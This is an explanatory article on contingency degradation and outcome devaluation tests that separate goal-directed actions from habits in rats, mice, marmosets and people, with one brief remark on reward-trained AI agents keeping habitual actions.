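# Contingency degradation tests of goal-directed and habitual behavior in animals, people and AI agents

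## Goal-directed actions, habits and the link between action and outcome

In a contingency degradation test, an experimenter trains an animal or a person to perform an action for a reward, then starts delivering the same reward whether or not the subject performs the action. A subject that was acting to get the reward should stop, because the action no longer makes a difference, while a subject that was acting from habit should continue. Psychologists have run these tests on rats, healthy volunteers and psychiatric patients, and in principle researchers could run them on any system that learns from reward, including artificial agents.

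If pressing a lever sometimes releases a food pellet, a hungry rat will press steadily after a few sessions, but its pressing alone doesn't show why, so a test is needed. The rat may press because it has learned that pressing produces pellets and it wants one. Or it may press because pellets have repeatedly followed presses and linked the movement to the surroundings, so that the sight of the lever now triggers a press without any thought of food. People usually describe such behavior in the first way. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) point out that people explain a rat at a lever and a scientist at an experiment in the same terms, saying that each believes something will follow, food or data, and desires it.

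*Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on the theory that two systems share the control of behavior, gives two conditions for a *goal-directed action*. The subject performs the action because it believes the action causes an outcome and because it currently wants that outcome. An *outcome* is the event an action earns, such as a food pellet, points in a game, or a document that a search brings up. For example, a rat presses because it believes that pressing produces pellets and it wants pellets. If either the belief or the desire is missing, the rat has no such reason to press. The rat doesn't have to put its belief into words, but its behavior must change when the effect of pressing changes or when it no longer wants the pellets.

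A *habit* is a response that the situation triggers because the response brought reward there in the past, regardless of what the response now causes or what the outcome is now worth. Psychologists describe it as a stimulus-response link. The stimulus is the box and the response is the press, while the pellet formed the link but is not part of it. In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, a chapter on the brain circuits behind unwanted thoughts and actions, Balleine writes that goal-directed control arises quickly and adapts easily but takes a lot of mental effort. Habits form slowly, take almost no effort to run and are hard to hold back once something has set them off. Habits are not a malfunction. Balleine gives the example of a driver who cruises along a freeway with hardly a thought, spots a police car in the mirror and at once begins to drive with care.

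Steady lever pressing for food does not show whether a rat's behavior is goal-directed or habitual. As long as the rat is hungry and the lever works, habit predicts steady pressing, and so does a desire for food combined with the belief that pressing earns it. Feeding the rat beforehand may not settle the question. On Balleine's account, habits depend on the animal's general level of arousal or drive, so a full rat may slow down regardless of what the lever earns. *Actions and Habits* treats the two systems as working in parallel and adding their contributions, so a given rate of pressing can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to change either the rat's belief that pressing earns food or its desire for that food, and leave the rest of the situation alone.

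### Making the outcome unwanted

Outcome devaluation reduces the desire for an outcome after training, then tests whether the action that produced it declines. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of pressing. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. The illness came from lithium chloride injections, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Some rats developed an aversion to the pellet they had worked for, while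 the control rats developed one to the free pellet. When the lever was returned, the first group pressed it less than the controls did.

Sickness or a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference, because the control rats had also been ill and had also lost their taste for a familiar food. Adams and Dickinson also checked, in later relearning tests, that the two aversions were similarly strong. In the second of their two experiments, both foods arrived in strict alternation within every session, so the rats had met both in the same surroundings, and the earned pellet was special only in that pressing had produced it. If the rats had merely come to dislike a place where they found pellets they were averse to, they should have pressed less whichever pellet that was.

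The lever produced no pellets during the test. Such an *extinction test* measures what the subject learned earlier while teaching it as little as possible. If the lever had kept delivering the foul pellets, the unpleasant result of each press could have weakened even a pure habit, without the rat needing to know in advance what the lever earned. Without pellets, the rat's new distaste could reduce its pressing only if it combined two things it had learned at different times, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now disgusting. Pressing also tends to decline when it produces nothing, so the measure is the difference between the groups, not the decline in either one.

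A devaluation test can still mislead, because an animal can act on an outcome's new value only if it has learned that value. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed for sucrose in a single session and then fell ill once. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less. The others' continued pressing could be mistaken for a habit, though one session is very little time to form one. Robert Rescorla, however, found a drop in responding without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues think the difference lies in how close a response is to eating. In their view, a response made just before eating changes at once, while one made a step earlier changes only after the animal has experienced the food as bad.

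### Cutting the causal link

Contingency degradation leaves the desire alone and goes for the belief. The rat still wants pellets, and it still gets them, but pressing no longer has anything to do with it. To say exactly when that is so, psychologists need a number for the strength of the link. The usual one is ΔP ("delta P"), the probability of the outcome when the subject acts minus its probability when the subject does not act:

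ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|no A)

Here O is the outcome, A is the action, and the vertical bar means "given". This difference is the *contingency* between action and outcome. It ranges from +1, a perfect positive link, to −1, where the action reliably prevents the outcome. *Context and Time in Causal Learning*, a 2013 paper on how people judge causes, compares it to a one-way correlation coefficient.

In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) had volunteers choose when to press a space bar for small sums of money. Each two-minute block was divided into 120 one-second slots that the volunteers could not see. In one block, a slot with a press had a 0.6 chance of paying out and a slot without a press never paid, so ΔP was 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. In another block, the chance was 0.6 either way,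 so ΔP was 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A volunteer who pressed in every slot could expect 72 payments in either block, while one who never pressed could expect none in the first block and 72 in the second.

*Contingency degradation* means bringing ΔP down to zero in this way, by delivering the outcome as often without the action as with it. An experimenter can also make ΔP negative. If the chance of a payment without a press rises to 0.9 while the chance with a press stays at 0.6, ΔP becomes −0.3. Constant pressing would still bring 72 payments, but not pressing at all would bring 108. This is a *reversed contingency*, which psychologists also call omission because the subject earns more by omitting the action. Balleine expects a goal-directed subject to stop pressing even faster under this arrangement than when ΔP is zero, because each press now lowers its chance of a payment.

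In all three arrangements a payment follows 60 percent of presses, so somebody who looked only at what happens just after a press would notice no change. The *contiguity*, or closeness in time between an action and an outcome, stays constant. Contiguity can occur by chance without any contingency, but the two are easy to confuse, and for a long time many psychologists saw no need to separate them. *Temporal contingency* (Gallistel, Craig and Shahan, 2013) quotes the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, who held in 1948 that conditioning happens "presumably because of the temporal relation only".

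Rescorla tested that view in 1968, using a signal in place of the action used in lever experiments. Rats received shocks at random moments during a two-minute signal. Some rats received shocks only then, while others also received them at the same rate between signals, in gaps that averaged ten minutes. Signal and shock coincided equally often for every rat, but only the rats whose shocks were confined to the signal learned to react to it, so closeness in time was not enough for learning.

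Experimenters degrade a contingency by adding free outcomes instead of switching the lever off because switching it off removes both the contingency and the contiguity between press and outcome. Adding free outcomes lowers the contingency but, as Vaghi and colleagues argue, preserves the contiguity that drives stimulus-response habits, so a habitual presser still receives the reinforcement that built the habit. This argument assumes that habits depend only on contiguity. A habit that also needed a causal link between press and outcome would fade under free outcomes too.

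Calculating ΔP requires separate occasions to count, but a rat alone with a lever can press at any moment, so nobody can say how many times it did not press in the last minute. Gallistel and colleagues compare this to asking how many earthquakes London did not have last year. Experimenters can get around the problem by dividing time into slots. *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior* (Hammond, 1980) used one-second slots for rats. However, the experimenter chooses the width of the slots, and the probabilities depend on that choice. Pellets that arrive at random, one every ten seconds on average, have roughly a 10 percent chance of landing in a given second and a 63 percent chance of landing in a given ten seconds. Gallistel and colleagues would replace ΔP with a measure from information theory that needs no slots. It is the fraction of the uncertainty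 about when the next outcome will come that disappears once one knows when the other event, such as a press, occurred. Most experiments on habits still use ΔP, which is adequate when the experimenter fixes the slots in advance and programs the probabilities directly.

Devaluation tests are also run without outcomes, so the animal must rely on what it already knows. Contingency degradation usually delivers outcomes throughout, so the animal has to learn during the procedure that the link between action and outcome has changed, and a slow learner can appear habitual. Even so, there is evidence that both tests detect the same distinction between goal-directed and habitual behavior. Balleine reports that rodents with damage to the prelimbic cortex, the posterior dorsomedial striatum or the mediodorsal thalamus, three connected brain regions, went on responding as if neither the contingency nor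 the outcome's value had changed. Inactivating a neighboring region, the dorsolateral striatum, made well-practiced actions sensitive again to changes in both.

### Schedules and amounts of training

Whether a rat passes either test depends on how it learned to press. Two kinds of reward rule are common. On a *ratio schedule* each response has a fixed chance of bringing a reward, so faster responding earns more. If one press in twenty brings a pellet on average, a rat pressing twenty times a minute earns about one pellet a minute, and a rat pressing forty times earns about two. On an *interval schedule* a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next response collects it. Perez and Dickinson compare this to nectar, which regenerates after an animal depletes it. If a pellet becomes available about once a minute, a rat pressing forty times a minute earns hardly more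 than one pressing twenty times.

Researchers nearly missed the devaluation effect because of the difference between ratio and interval schedules. Perez and Dickinson note that all attempts before 1981 to show the effect in lever-pressing rats failed, and that all of them used interval schedules, whereas Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule. In 1983, Dickinson and two colleagues compared ratio-trained and interval-trained rats, matching the chance of a pellet per press in one comparison and the rate of pellets in another. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. So neither the probability nor the rate of reward determines whether an animal's behavior is goal-directed.

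The other factor is repetition. *Overtraining* means training that continues well after performance has stopped improving. Balleine describes actions as sensitive to contingency and value early in training and insensitive after long practice. An overtrained rat and a moderately trained one may press a lever at the same rate and differ only when an experimenter changes what the lever does.

The same question arises for artificial agents that learn from reward. A developer might train an agent on tasks where searching a document store leads to correct answers, and the agent might keep searching when it already has the answer. Such an action is a *habitual means*, an action that an agent learned as a way to an end and keeps performing when it no longer serves that end. Someone who infers an agent's goals from its behavior could then attribute to it a goal it does not have.

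## Ways of breaking the link between action and outcome

To bring ΔP to zero, an experimenter has to make a pellet equally likely whether or not the rat presses. Adding a timer that drops free pellets at random doesn't achieve this if presses still produce pellets as before. Suppose each second with a press has a 5 percent chance of producing a pellet, and the timer adds an independent 5 percent chance in every second, whatever the rat is doing. The probability of a pellet is then 0.05 in a second without a press. In a second with a press, the probability of at least one pellet is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.0975. ΔP is therefore 0.0475, only slightly below its original value of 0.05, so the rat still has good reason to keep pressing.

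Pressing speed causes another difficulty. If each press has its own 5 percent chance of producing a pellet, a rat that presses once in a given second has a 5 percent chance of getting one in that second, while a rat that presses three times has a 14 percent chance. The probabilities that the experimenter meant to fix therefore depend partly on how fast the rat presses.

### Setting the odds second by second

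Hammond avoided both difficulties in 1980 by dividing time into one-second slots and setting one chance of a reward for slots with a press and another for slots without. Hammond first trained 57 rats to press a lever for water under a strong positive contingency, then moved them to a weaker positive contingency, a zero contingency or a negative one. Pressing declined when the contingency shrank or turned negative.

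The most important result is that rats pressed more slowly after moving to a zero contingency, even though water was as likely to follow a press as before. Extinction, the fading of a response that no longer brings a reward, therefore cannot explain the slowdown.

Later experiments with rats commonly keep the one-second slots and set the probability of a pellet at 0.05. A 20-minute session has 1,200 slots. During ordinary training, only slots with a press can deliver a pellet, so a rat that presses in 600 of them earns about 600 × 0.05 = 30 pellets. A rat that never presses earns none, and one that presses in every slot earns about 60. The experimenter then sets the probability at 0.05 for slots without a press as well. The rat that presses in 600 slots now gets about 30 pellets from those and 30 from the other 600, and it would get about the same 60 if it pressed in every slot or never pressed.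 Chance makes the total vary between sessions, mostly from about 45 to 75 pellets, but pressing does not affect it.

An ideal observer that counted every press and pellet could detect the change within one session. After 600 seconds with a press and 600 without, the pellet frequencies in the two kinds of second would typically differ by about 0.013 by chance alone, while training would have led the observer to expect a difference of 0.05. Rats can take many sessions, perhaps partly because free pellets often arrive close to a press. If a rat presses in a random half of the seconds, half of the free pellets arrive in the second just after a press, and they look and taste exactly like the earned ones.

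### Two actions and two kinds of food

With a single lever and a single food, a rat may press less for several reasons. It may have learned that pressing no longer matters. But its food has also doubled, from 30 pellets to 60, so it is less hungry and spends more time at the tray collecting and eating, which leaves less time for pressing. The free pellets also reward whatever the rat is doing when they arrive, such as sniffing the tray, and this behavior then competes with pressing. Any of these last three effects could make a rat press less even if it knew nothing about the consequences of pressing.

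Free food can make an animal press a lever less because it is full, busy eating or losing interest in the task. To separate these effects from learning what the lever causes, experimenters teach each animal two actions that earn different outcomes. For a rat, the left lever might earn grain pellets and the right lever chocolate pellets. In the degradation phase, both levers still earn pellets as before, but free grain pellets also arrive, whichever lever is in the box. This breaks the link between the left lever and grain, because grain now comes without pressing, while chocolate still comes only from pressing the right lever. If the rat has learned what each lever causes, it should cut back on the left one in particular, whereas the other effects should reduce pressing on both.

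Animals respond selectively to contingency degradation. Dickinson and Mulatero reported in 1989 that free outcomes suppressed a response more when they matched the outcome that the response earned. Balleine describes a similar result that he and Dickinson published in 1998, in which changing the relationship between one action and its outcome did not affect the performance of other actions.

Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling one's world*, taught marmosets, which are small monkeys, to touch a shape on a screen for juice. Each of two actions earned a different juice. For two days the animals worked without free juice, one day for each reward. On the next two days they also received free juice during 12-minute sessions. In one session it was the juice the marmoset was earning, and in the other it was the alternative. The marmosets responded less only when the free juice matched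 the earned one. When it differed, they responded about as much as they did without free juice. So neither free juice alone nor the variety of juices could explain the drop.

Duan and colleagues give 0.1 as an example of the probability for earned juice and 0.067 for free juice, so ΔP fell only to about 0.033. A marmoset that touched the screen in every second of the session would get about 72 rewards, and one that never touched it would get about 48. Touching still brought more juice, so the marmosets that cut back were giving up some juice to save effort. A marmoset that kept touching at full speed would not have been making a mistake, so persistence under these values is weaker evidence of habit than persistence when ΔP is zero.

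The two-food design does not rule out an animal tiring of one food while still wanting the other. A rat given free grain may press the grain lever less simply because it has had enough grain. Whether this matters depends on the amounts. In the rat experiment described next, a rat that presses for half the time gets about 90 pellets of the free food in a day and about 30 of the other. At 45 milligrams each, 90 pellets weigh about 4 grams. The same experimenters offered each rat 25 grams of one food over an hour to put it off that food in a devaluation test. Rats probably still want grain after eating 4 grams over two sessions, and a later test without any food reduces the worry further.

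### The procedure in one experiment

Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, tested whether a history of cocaine makes rats less goal-directed. They gave 30 rats daily injections for 15 days: ten received saline, ten a moderate dose of cocaine and ten a high dose. Training began about a month later. One lever earned grain pellets and the other earned chocolate-flavored pellets, in separate sessions each day. At first every press earned a pellet. The experimenters then lowered the chance to one in five, one in ten and one in twenty, using this ratio schedule because it discourages habits.

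The rats then took a devaluation test. Each rat ate its fill of one kind of pellet and was immediately given access to both levers, which delivered no pellets for the first five minutes. All three groups preferred the lever for the food they had not just eaten. The rats therefore knew which lever earned which food and used that knowledge to choose between them.

For the degradation phase, Halbout and colleagues divided each 20-minute session into one-second periods. Only the first press in a period counted, which removed the advantage of rapid pressing, and it had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. In every period without a press, a free pellet arrived with the same probability of 0.05. Half the rats always received grain as the free pellet, and the rest always received chocolate. Each rat received the same kind in both of its daily sessions, so the free pellets matched what one lever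 earned and differed from what the other earned. *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior in a Rat Model*, a study of a rat model of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, used the same 5 percent rule and also ran two 20-minute sessions a day, for four or five days.

Under this rule, a rat whose free pellets are grain gets about 60 pellets in the session with the chocolate lever, however much it presses. Each second with a press brings chocolate with probability 0.05, and each second without one brings grain with the same probability. The rat also gets about 60 pellets in the session with the grain lever, which is good for the experiment because the total amount of food and the time needed to eat it are the same in both sessions. But it also means that pressing the chocolate lever earns no extra food and only exchanges some grain for chocolate, so a rat that doesn't care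 which pellet it gets has no reason to press either lever.

Over ten days of degradation, pressing declined somewhat on both levers, by similar amounts in all groups, and the rats did not selectively reduce their pressing on the degraded lever. Halbout and colleagues write that this happens often. They also gave the rats two five-minute choice tests with both levers present and no pellets. After five days of degradation, no group preferred either lever. After ten days, the cocaine-treated rats avoided the degraded lever, while the saline rats still showed no preference.

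The healthy rats probably persisted because they had not yet learned that the contingency had changed. Habit is a less likely explanation, because the same rats had passed the devaluation test on the same two levers. Halbout and colleagues point out that learning about such a change can take many sessions, and that their two pellets were very similar, which may have slowed it further. The evidence for the cocaine effect is moderate. The groups were small, and the dose that made rats differ reliably from the saline group depended on how the choice test was scored. It was the high dose when the researchers compared the difference in press rates, and the moderate dose when they compared the percentage of presses on the degraded lever.

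Cocaine may speed up this learning by helping a rat associate the box with food, without making the rat more deliberate in general. Halbout and colleagues suggest that a rat keeps track of free pellets by learning about the place where they arrive. If the box alone predicts grain well, a press adds little to the prediction, and the rat presses less. Other experiments show that cocaine strengthens learning about signals of reward.

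### Four procedures under one name

Researchers use "contingency degradation" for several different arrangements. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* uses it to mean sensitivity to an omission schedule, which other papers call a reversed contingency. In many mouse experiments, it means that responses no longer produce any reward. Plain extinction also brings ΔP to zero, though few people would call it degradation.

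The table below compares these arrangements using one set of numbers. The session lasts 1,200 seconds. In training, each second with a press produced a pellet with probability 0.05, so a rat that pressed in half of the seconds earned about 30 pellets. In the matched-rate procedure, the dispenser delivers a pellet with probability 0.025 in every second, whether or not the rat presses, which also gives about 30 pellets.

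| Procedure | Chance of a pellet in a second with a press | Chance in a second without a press | ΔP | Pellets if pressing half the time | Pellets if never pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 30 | 0 |
| Free pellets added while presses still pay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Presses pay nothing, pellets arrive at a matched rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
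| Reversed contingency | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 30 | 60 |
| Plain extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In three of the four procedures, ΔP is zero and the rat loses nothing by stopping, so ΔP alone is not enough to tell which procedure an experimenter used. The procedures differ in what else changes along with ΔP.

If a rat gets free pellets while lever presses still earn pellets, the habit of pressing is still rewarded, so a fall in pressing is good evidence that the rat has learned that pressing causes food. But the extra food could also reduce pressing, as could rewards for competing behavior, so the procedure needs a second action and a second outcome as controls. Continued pressing wastes only effort here, so it is weaker evidence of habit than continued pressing when pressing loses food.

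#### The mouse version

The matched-rate procedure is common in experiments where mice poke their noses into holes for food. In *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in mice*, Pitts, Li and Gourley (2018) first trained mice to poke into two holes. In the "non-degraded" session they covered one hole and gave a pellet for about half of the pokes into the other. The next day they swapped which hole was covered and delivered pellets at the rate the mouse had earned them the day before, whether or not it poked. They classed a mouse as goal-directed if it poked less on the degraded day, and as habitual if it poked equally on both days.

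Because the matched rate gives the mouse no more food than it got the day before, satiety is less of a concern. But the procedure also removes the closeness in time between poke and pellet. In the non-degraded session, every pellet follows a poke. *Social Isolation in Adolescence Disrupts Cortical Development and Goal-Dependent Decision-Making in Adulthood* (Hinton, Li and colleagues, 2019) used the same method, and only about 7 percent of pellets in the degraded session arrived within two seconds of a poke. Under these conditions, a habit built up by rewards could weaken for lack of reinforcement, even if the mouse had no idea what its pokes caused. A drop in poking is therefore weaker evidence of goal-directed control than a drop in pressing when presses are still rewarded.

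Continued poking is also hard to interpret. Pitts and colleagues report that healthy mice at first poked less in the degraded session, but after four more days of training on an interval schedule, they poked about as much in both sessions. The researchers interpret this as a habit, and they may be right. But interval training also accustoms mice to long runs of unrewarded pokes, so they have less reason to notice when pokes stop producing rewards.

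Comparing the two sessions can also exaggerate sensitivity. The mice poked more in the non-degraded session than on the last day of training. In one group of healthy mice, poking in the degraded session was lower than on that last day, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between sessions came both from mice speeding up when half their pokes earned a reward and from mice slowing down when none did. The degraded session always came a day after the non-degraded one, so anything that reduced poking from one day to the next would have looked like sensitivity to the contingency.

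#### Reversed contingency and extinction

Under a reversed contingency, a rat that keeps pressing gets less food. In the table's example, a rat that presses half the time gets 30 pellets and one that stops gets 60. The persistent rat is giving up food that it wants, so its pressing is harder to dismiss as indifference than pressing at zero contingency. However, presses in this version never produce pellets, so a habit goes unrewarded, just as it does in the mouse procedure. The free pellets also reinforce whatever the rat does instead of pressing, and this alone could draw it away from the lever. An experimenter can keep presses rewarded by leaving the chance of a pellet after a press at 0.05 and raising the chance without a press to 0.10. A rat that presses half the time then gets about 90 pellets, and one that stops gets 120.

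Plain extinction stops the food, which removes the contingency and the contiguity together. The rat may also become less aroused or notice that food no longer arrives in the box. Pressing will usually decline whether it was goal-directed or habitual, so an experimenter can learn little from the decline alone.

### Pressing during the change and choosing afterwards

Experimenters can measure a response while the new contingency is in force, or they can later offer a choice that produces no outcomes. The two methods measure somewhat different things, because responding during the change depends partly on how fast the animal learns. In an experiment by Pitts and colleagues, one group of mice had received a virus that disrupted signaling in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. In the first test, these mice kept poking even though poking no longer produced rewards. After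 two more sessions, they reduced their poking as the other mice did. The researchers concluded that the treatment had delayed the learning without blocking it, which a single session could not have shown.

Free pellets can also mask what an animal has learned from degradation. According to Halbout and colleagues, a free reward immediately affects which action an animal performs, and this can counteract the learning. For example, a grain pellet might remind a rat of the lever that used to earn grain and lead it to press that lever again. This was evidently not a serious problem in the marmoset study, where responding fell during the degraded sessions themselves, but it may have been in the cocaine study, where the rats' learning appeared only when the pellets stopped.

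A choice test in extinction removes the free pellets and prevents further learning about them. It also compares two levers within the same few minutes, so a rat that is generally sluggish doesn't look goal-directed for that reason. Hinton and colleagues gave their mice a ten-minute test of this kind the day after degradation, but it doesn't fix a problem with the mouse procedure. Responses at one hole had been rewarded in its last session and responses at the other had not, so a mouse could prefer the first hole because that response had been rewarded more recently. In the two-food design, both levers still produced food at the same rate, so a difference in recent reward can't explain a preference.

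The timing of the choice test also matters. Halbout and colleagues found no difference between groups after five days but did find one after ten. In an earlier experiment they discuss, rats treated with amphetamine gave up the degraded action well before untreated rats did, but a final choice test showed no difference between the groups because the untreated rats had also learned by then. In Dieterich, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), *Chronic corticosterone administration induces negative valence and impairs positive valence behaviors*, the choice test came only after pressing on the degraded lever had dropped sharply in both untreated mice and mice given a stress hormone. A test at that point could show whether the mice remembered what they had learned, but it was poorly suited to showing whether one group had learned more slowly.

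Offering a choice may also change the behavior the experimenter wants to measure. Halbout and colleagues cite evidence that rats trained on two actions for two foods in the same box stay goal-directed even after extensive training, and they suggest that having to choose at the test encourages goal-directed control. If so, the design that best rules out satiety and loss of motivation also makes habits less likely to appear. An experimenter who finds no habit with two levers can't assume that the same amount of training on one lever would have produced none.

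## How much training makes rats insensitive

Experimenters who want to produce a habit usually overtrain the animal. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, which simulates the change to habit on a computer, credits Adams, Dickinson's co-author on the 1981 devaluation experiment, with first finding that overtraining removes the effect of devaluation. According to the paper, a long series of studies replicated the finding.

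It is unclear how much training makes rats insensitive, because they have become insensitive after about 360 rewarded presses in some experiments and stayed sensitive after more than 1,000 in others. Most of this evidence comes from devaluation tests. Only a few experimenters have changed the contingency after different amounts of training, so claims about overtraining and contingency degradation often assume that training affects performance on both tests in the same way.

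### The classic experiments

In 1982, Adams trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, with every press rewarded, until they had made either 100 or 500 presses. He then devalued the pellets by pairing them with illness and tested the rats with a lever that no longer delivered food. Devaluation reduced pressing in the 100-press group but not in the 500-press group. Both groups had learned on the same schedule, so the amount of training must have made the difference.

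But more training changes several things at once. A rat that has made 500 rewarded presses has also eaten 500 pellets while hungry, so it has a lot of evidence that the pellets are worth having. In 1995, Dickinson and four colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then reduced their hunger and tested them without pellets. Reduced hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had eaten the pellets in the less hungry state before the test.

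After extended training, even rats with that experience kept pressing, which looked like a habit. A second experiment traced their persistence to the extra pellets they had eaten while hungry, not to the extra presses. When the researchers gave overtrained rats more chances to eat the pellets while less hungry, reduced hunger again lowered their pressing. So these rats still took the value of the pellets into account, but they needed more evidence that it had changed. This explanation is less convincing for rats that refuse a pellet outright because it made them ill.

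In a 1998 experiment, Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith gave rats either short or long training in lever pressing, then reversed the contingency so that pressing reduced the food they received. The rats with long training learned less readily to hold back. This result showed that overtraining can reduce sensitivity to the link between action and outcome, as well as to the outcome's value.

### Changing the contingency after long training

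Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used both tests on the same mice in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They held each mouse's head still, in a setup designed so that a microscope could follow single neurons for weeks. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. At first every press earned a drink. Once a mouse had made 50 presses on two days in a row, it spent one day on a 15-second interval schedule and then moved to a 30-second schedule, on which a drink became available about every 30 seconds. Some mice trained on this schedule for one hour a day for two days, and others for seven days.

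In the devaluation test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to either the flavor it had worked for or the other one, then ten minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. Mice trained for two sessions pressed less after drinking the flavor they had earned than after drinking the other one. Mice trained for seven sessions pressed about equally after either flavor.

Manusky and colleagues then reversed the contingency for an hour. A drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock. A mouse that never pressed would get about 180 drinks, while one that pressed at least once every 20 seconds would get none. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, in a ten-minute test without drinks.

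This is good evidence that five extra sessions of interval training can affect both tests. However, before the reversal, all the mice had taken the devaluation test and practiced again on the old schedule, so the briefly trained mice had completed more than two sessions by then. The comparison also used the number of presses, so it may partly reflect a faster starting rate in the overtrained mice. But when Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, the region associated with habits, overtrained mice became sensitive to both changes. A faster starting rate alone would not explain the overtrained mice's insensitivity to devaluation.

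The matched-rate experiment by Pitts and colleagues, in which four more days of interval training made healthy mice insensitive, points the same way.

Animals that have practiced on ratio schedules seem to stay sensitive for longer. In *Updating of action–outcome associations*, rats needed about 11 sessions to reach a steady level of performance on a schedule where one press in 20 earned a pellet on average. The experimenters then made pellets independent of pressing for one group. The rats in this group with normal brain function, only about seven animals, pressed significantly less in the third such session than in the first. In the experiment by Dieterich and colleagues, the mice that sharply reduced their pressing had practiced extensively on two levers on the same 1-in-20 schedule. Pellets from the degraded lever then arrived at a rate that depended on pressing at the other lever.

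Neither experiment compared short and long ratio training, so they can't show whether longer training made the animals slower to adjust. In the mouse experiment, presses on the degraded lever also stopped earning anything, so even habitual pressing might have faded. Still, after extended ratio training, these animals did not keep pressing regardless of what their presses caused.

### When control by the outcome lasts or grows

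Some experimenters have found no habit in overtrained rats. In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported that rats were still sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Their rats had learned two responses that earned two different foods, and later researchers came to think that this design keeps behavior goal-directed.

Rats can also stay goal-directed after extended training without the two-food design. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested whether control by the outcome strengthens with practice. They trained rats on random ratio schedules, where the number of presses per reward varies, and on fixed ratio schedules, where it doesn't. Early in training, presses and rewards were closer together in time for some rats than for others, but both groups were equally goal-directed, and their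 goal-directed control appeared to grow with training. It also survived extended training in which every press earned a reward. Adams had used that schedule to produce the original overtraining effect, so interval schedules can't explain the disagreement.

Rats can go from insensitive to sensitive with more training, even on interval schedules. In Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019), *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, moderately trained rats were sensitive to devaluation if a reward became available about every 15 seconds, but not if it became available about every 45 seconds. With longer training, the rats on the 45-second schedule became sensitive too. A better explanation for their earlier insensitivity than habit is that rats need enough experience of presses followed by pellets to learn what pressing does, and they get it slowly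 on a sparse schedule. Someone who tested them only once, after moderate training, might have concluded instead that a sparse schedule produces habits quickly.

Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, followed this development for a month. Rats worked for 30 minutes a day on a schedule that made one pellet available per minute on average. Separate groups took a devaluation test after 2, 8 and 16 sessions, and the 16-session group took another after 31. By these tests, the rats had earned at most about 60, 240, 480 and 930 pellets, not counting preliminary training. Only the test after 16 sessions showed a significant effect of devaluation.

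The early and late insensitivity probably have different causes. When the rats could choose between the trained lever and an unfamiliar one, those with 31 sessions strongly preferred the trained lever. Those with two sessions pressed both about equally, so they had not yet formed a habit of pressing a particular lever. Early in training, the rats also pressed too little for devaluation to reduce their pressing much. After devaluation, the groups with 2, 8 and 16 sessions all pressed at similar rates, and the 16-session group stood out because it pressed much more when the food was still valuable.

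The evidence for habit at 31 sessions is only suggestive. The group had just ten rats, so an effect may exist even though it did not reach significance, and the rats had already been through one devaluation test. Iguchi and colleagues note that other laboratories have found sensitivity after far less training, and suggest that their albino strain may learn more slowly than the pigmented strains used elsewhere. If so, a session count that holds for one strain may not apply to another.

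### Ratio schedules, interval schedules and choice

The 1983 experiment by Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams showed that ratio and interval schedules have different effects even when reward is matched. Perez and Dickinson add that, in the comparison with equal pellet rates, the interval rats pressed more slowly, so each of their presses was more likely to earn a pellet than a ratio rat's press. This still did not make the interval rats goal-directed.

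Mice show a similar difference. In *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, mice spent six days earning a pellet for every press, then 14 days on either a ratio or an interval schedule that gradually became more demanding. The ratio schedule ended with one pellet per 20 presses on average, and the interval schedule with one pellet becoming available about every 60 seconds. The ratio mice acted in a goal-directed way and the interval mice acted from habit, although both groups trained for the same number of days.

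An interval schedule doesn't guarantee a habit either, because it matters whether the animal has another action to choose. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) gave one group of rats two levers at the same time, one that earned grain pellets and one that earned a sugar solution, both on interval schedules. A second group had a single lever that earned one of the foods on the same kind of schedule, and received the other food at the same rate without pressing.

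Extensive training made the rats with one lever insensitive to devaluation, but the rats with two levers stayed sensitive. The two-lever rats pressed less for the devalued food even when tested with one lever at a time, so the effect must come from having a choice during training rather than during the test. One explanation is that a rat that moves between levers keeps experiencing periods when it isn't pressing a given lever and that lever's food doesn't come. The next section discusses theories that use this idea.

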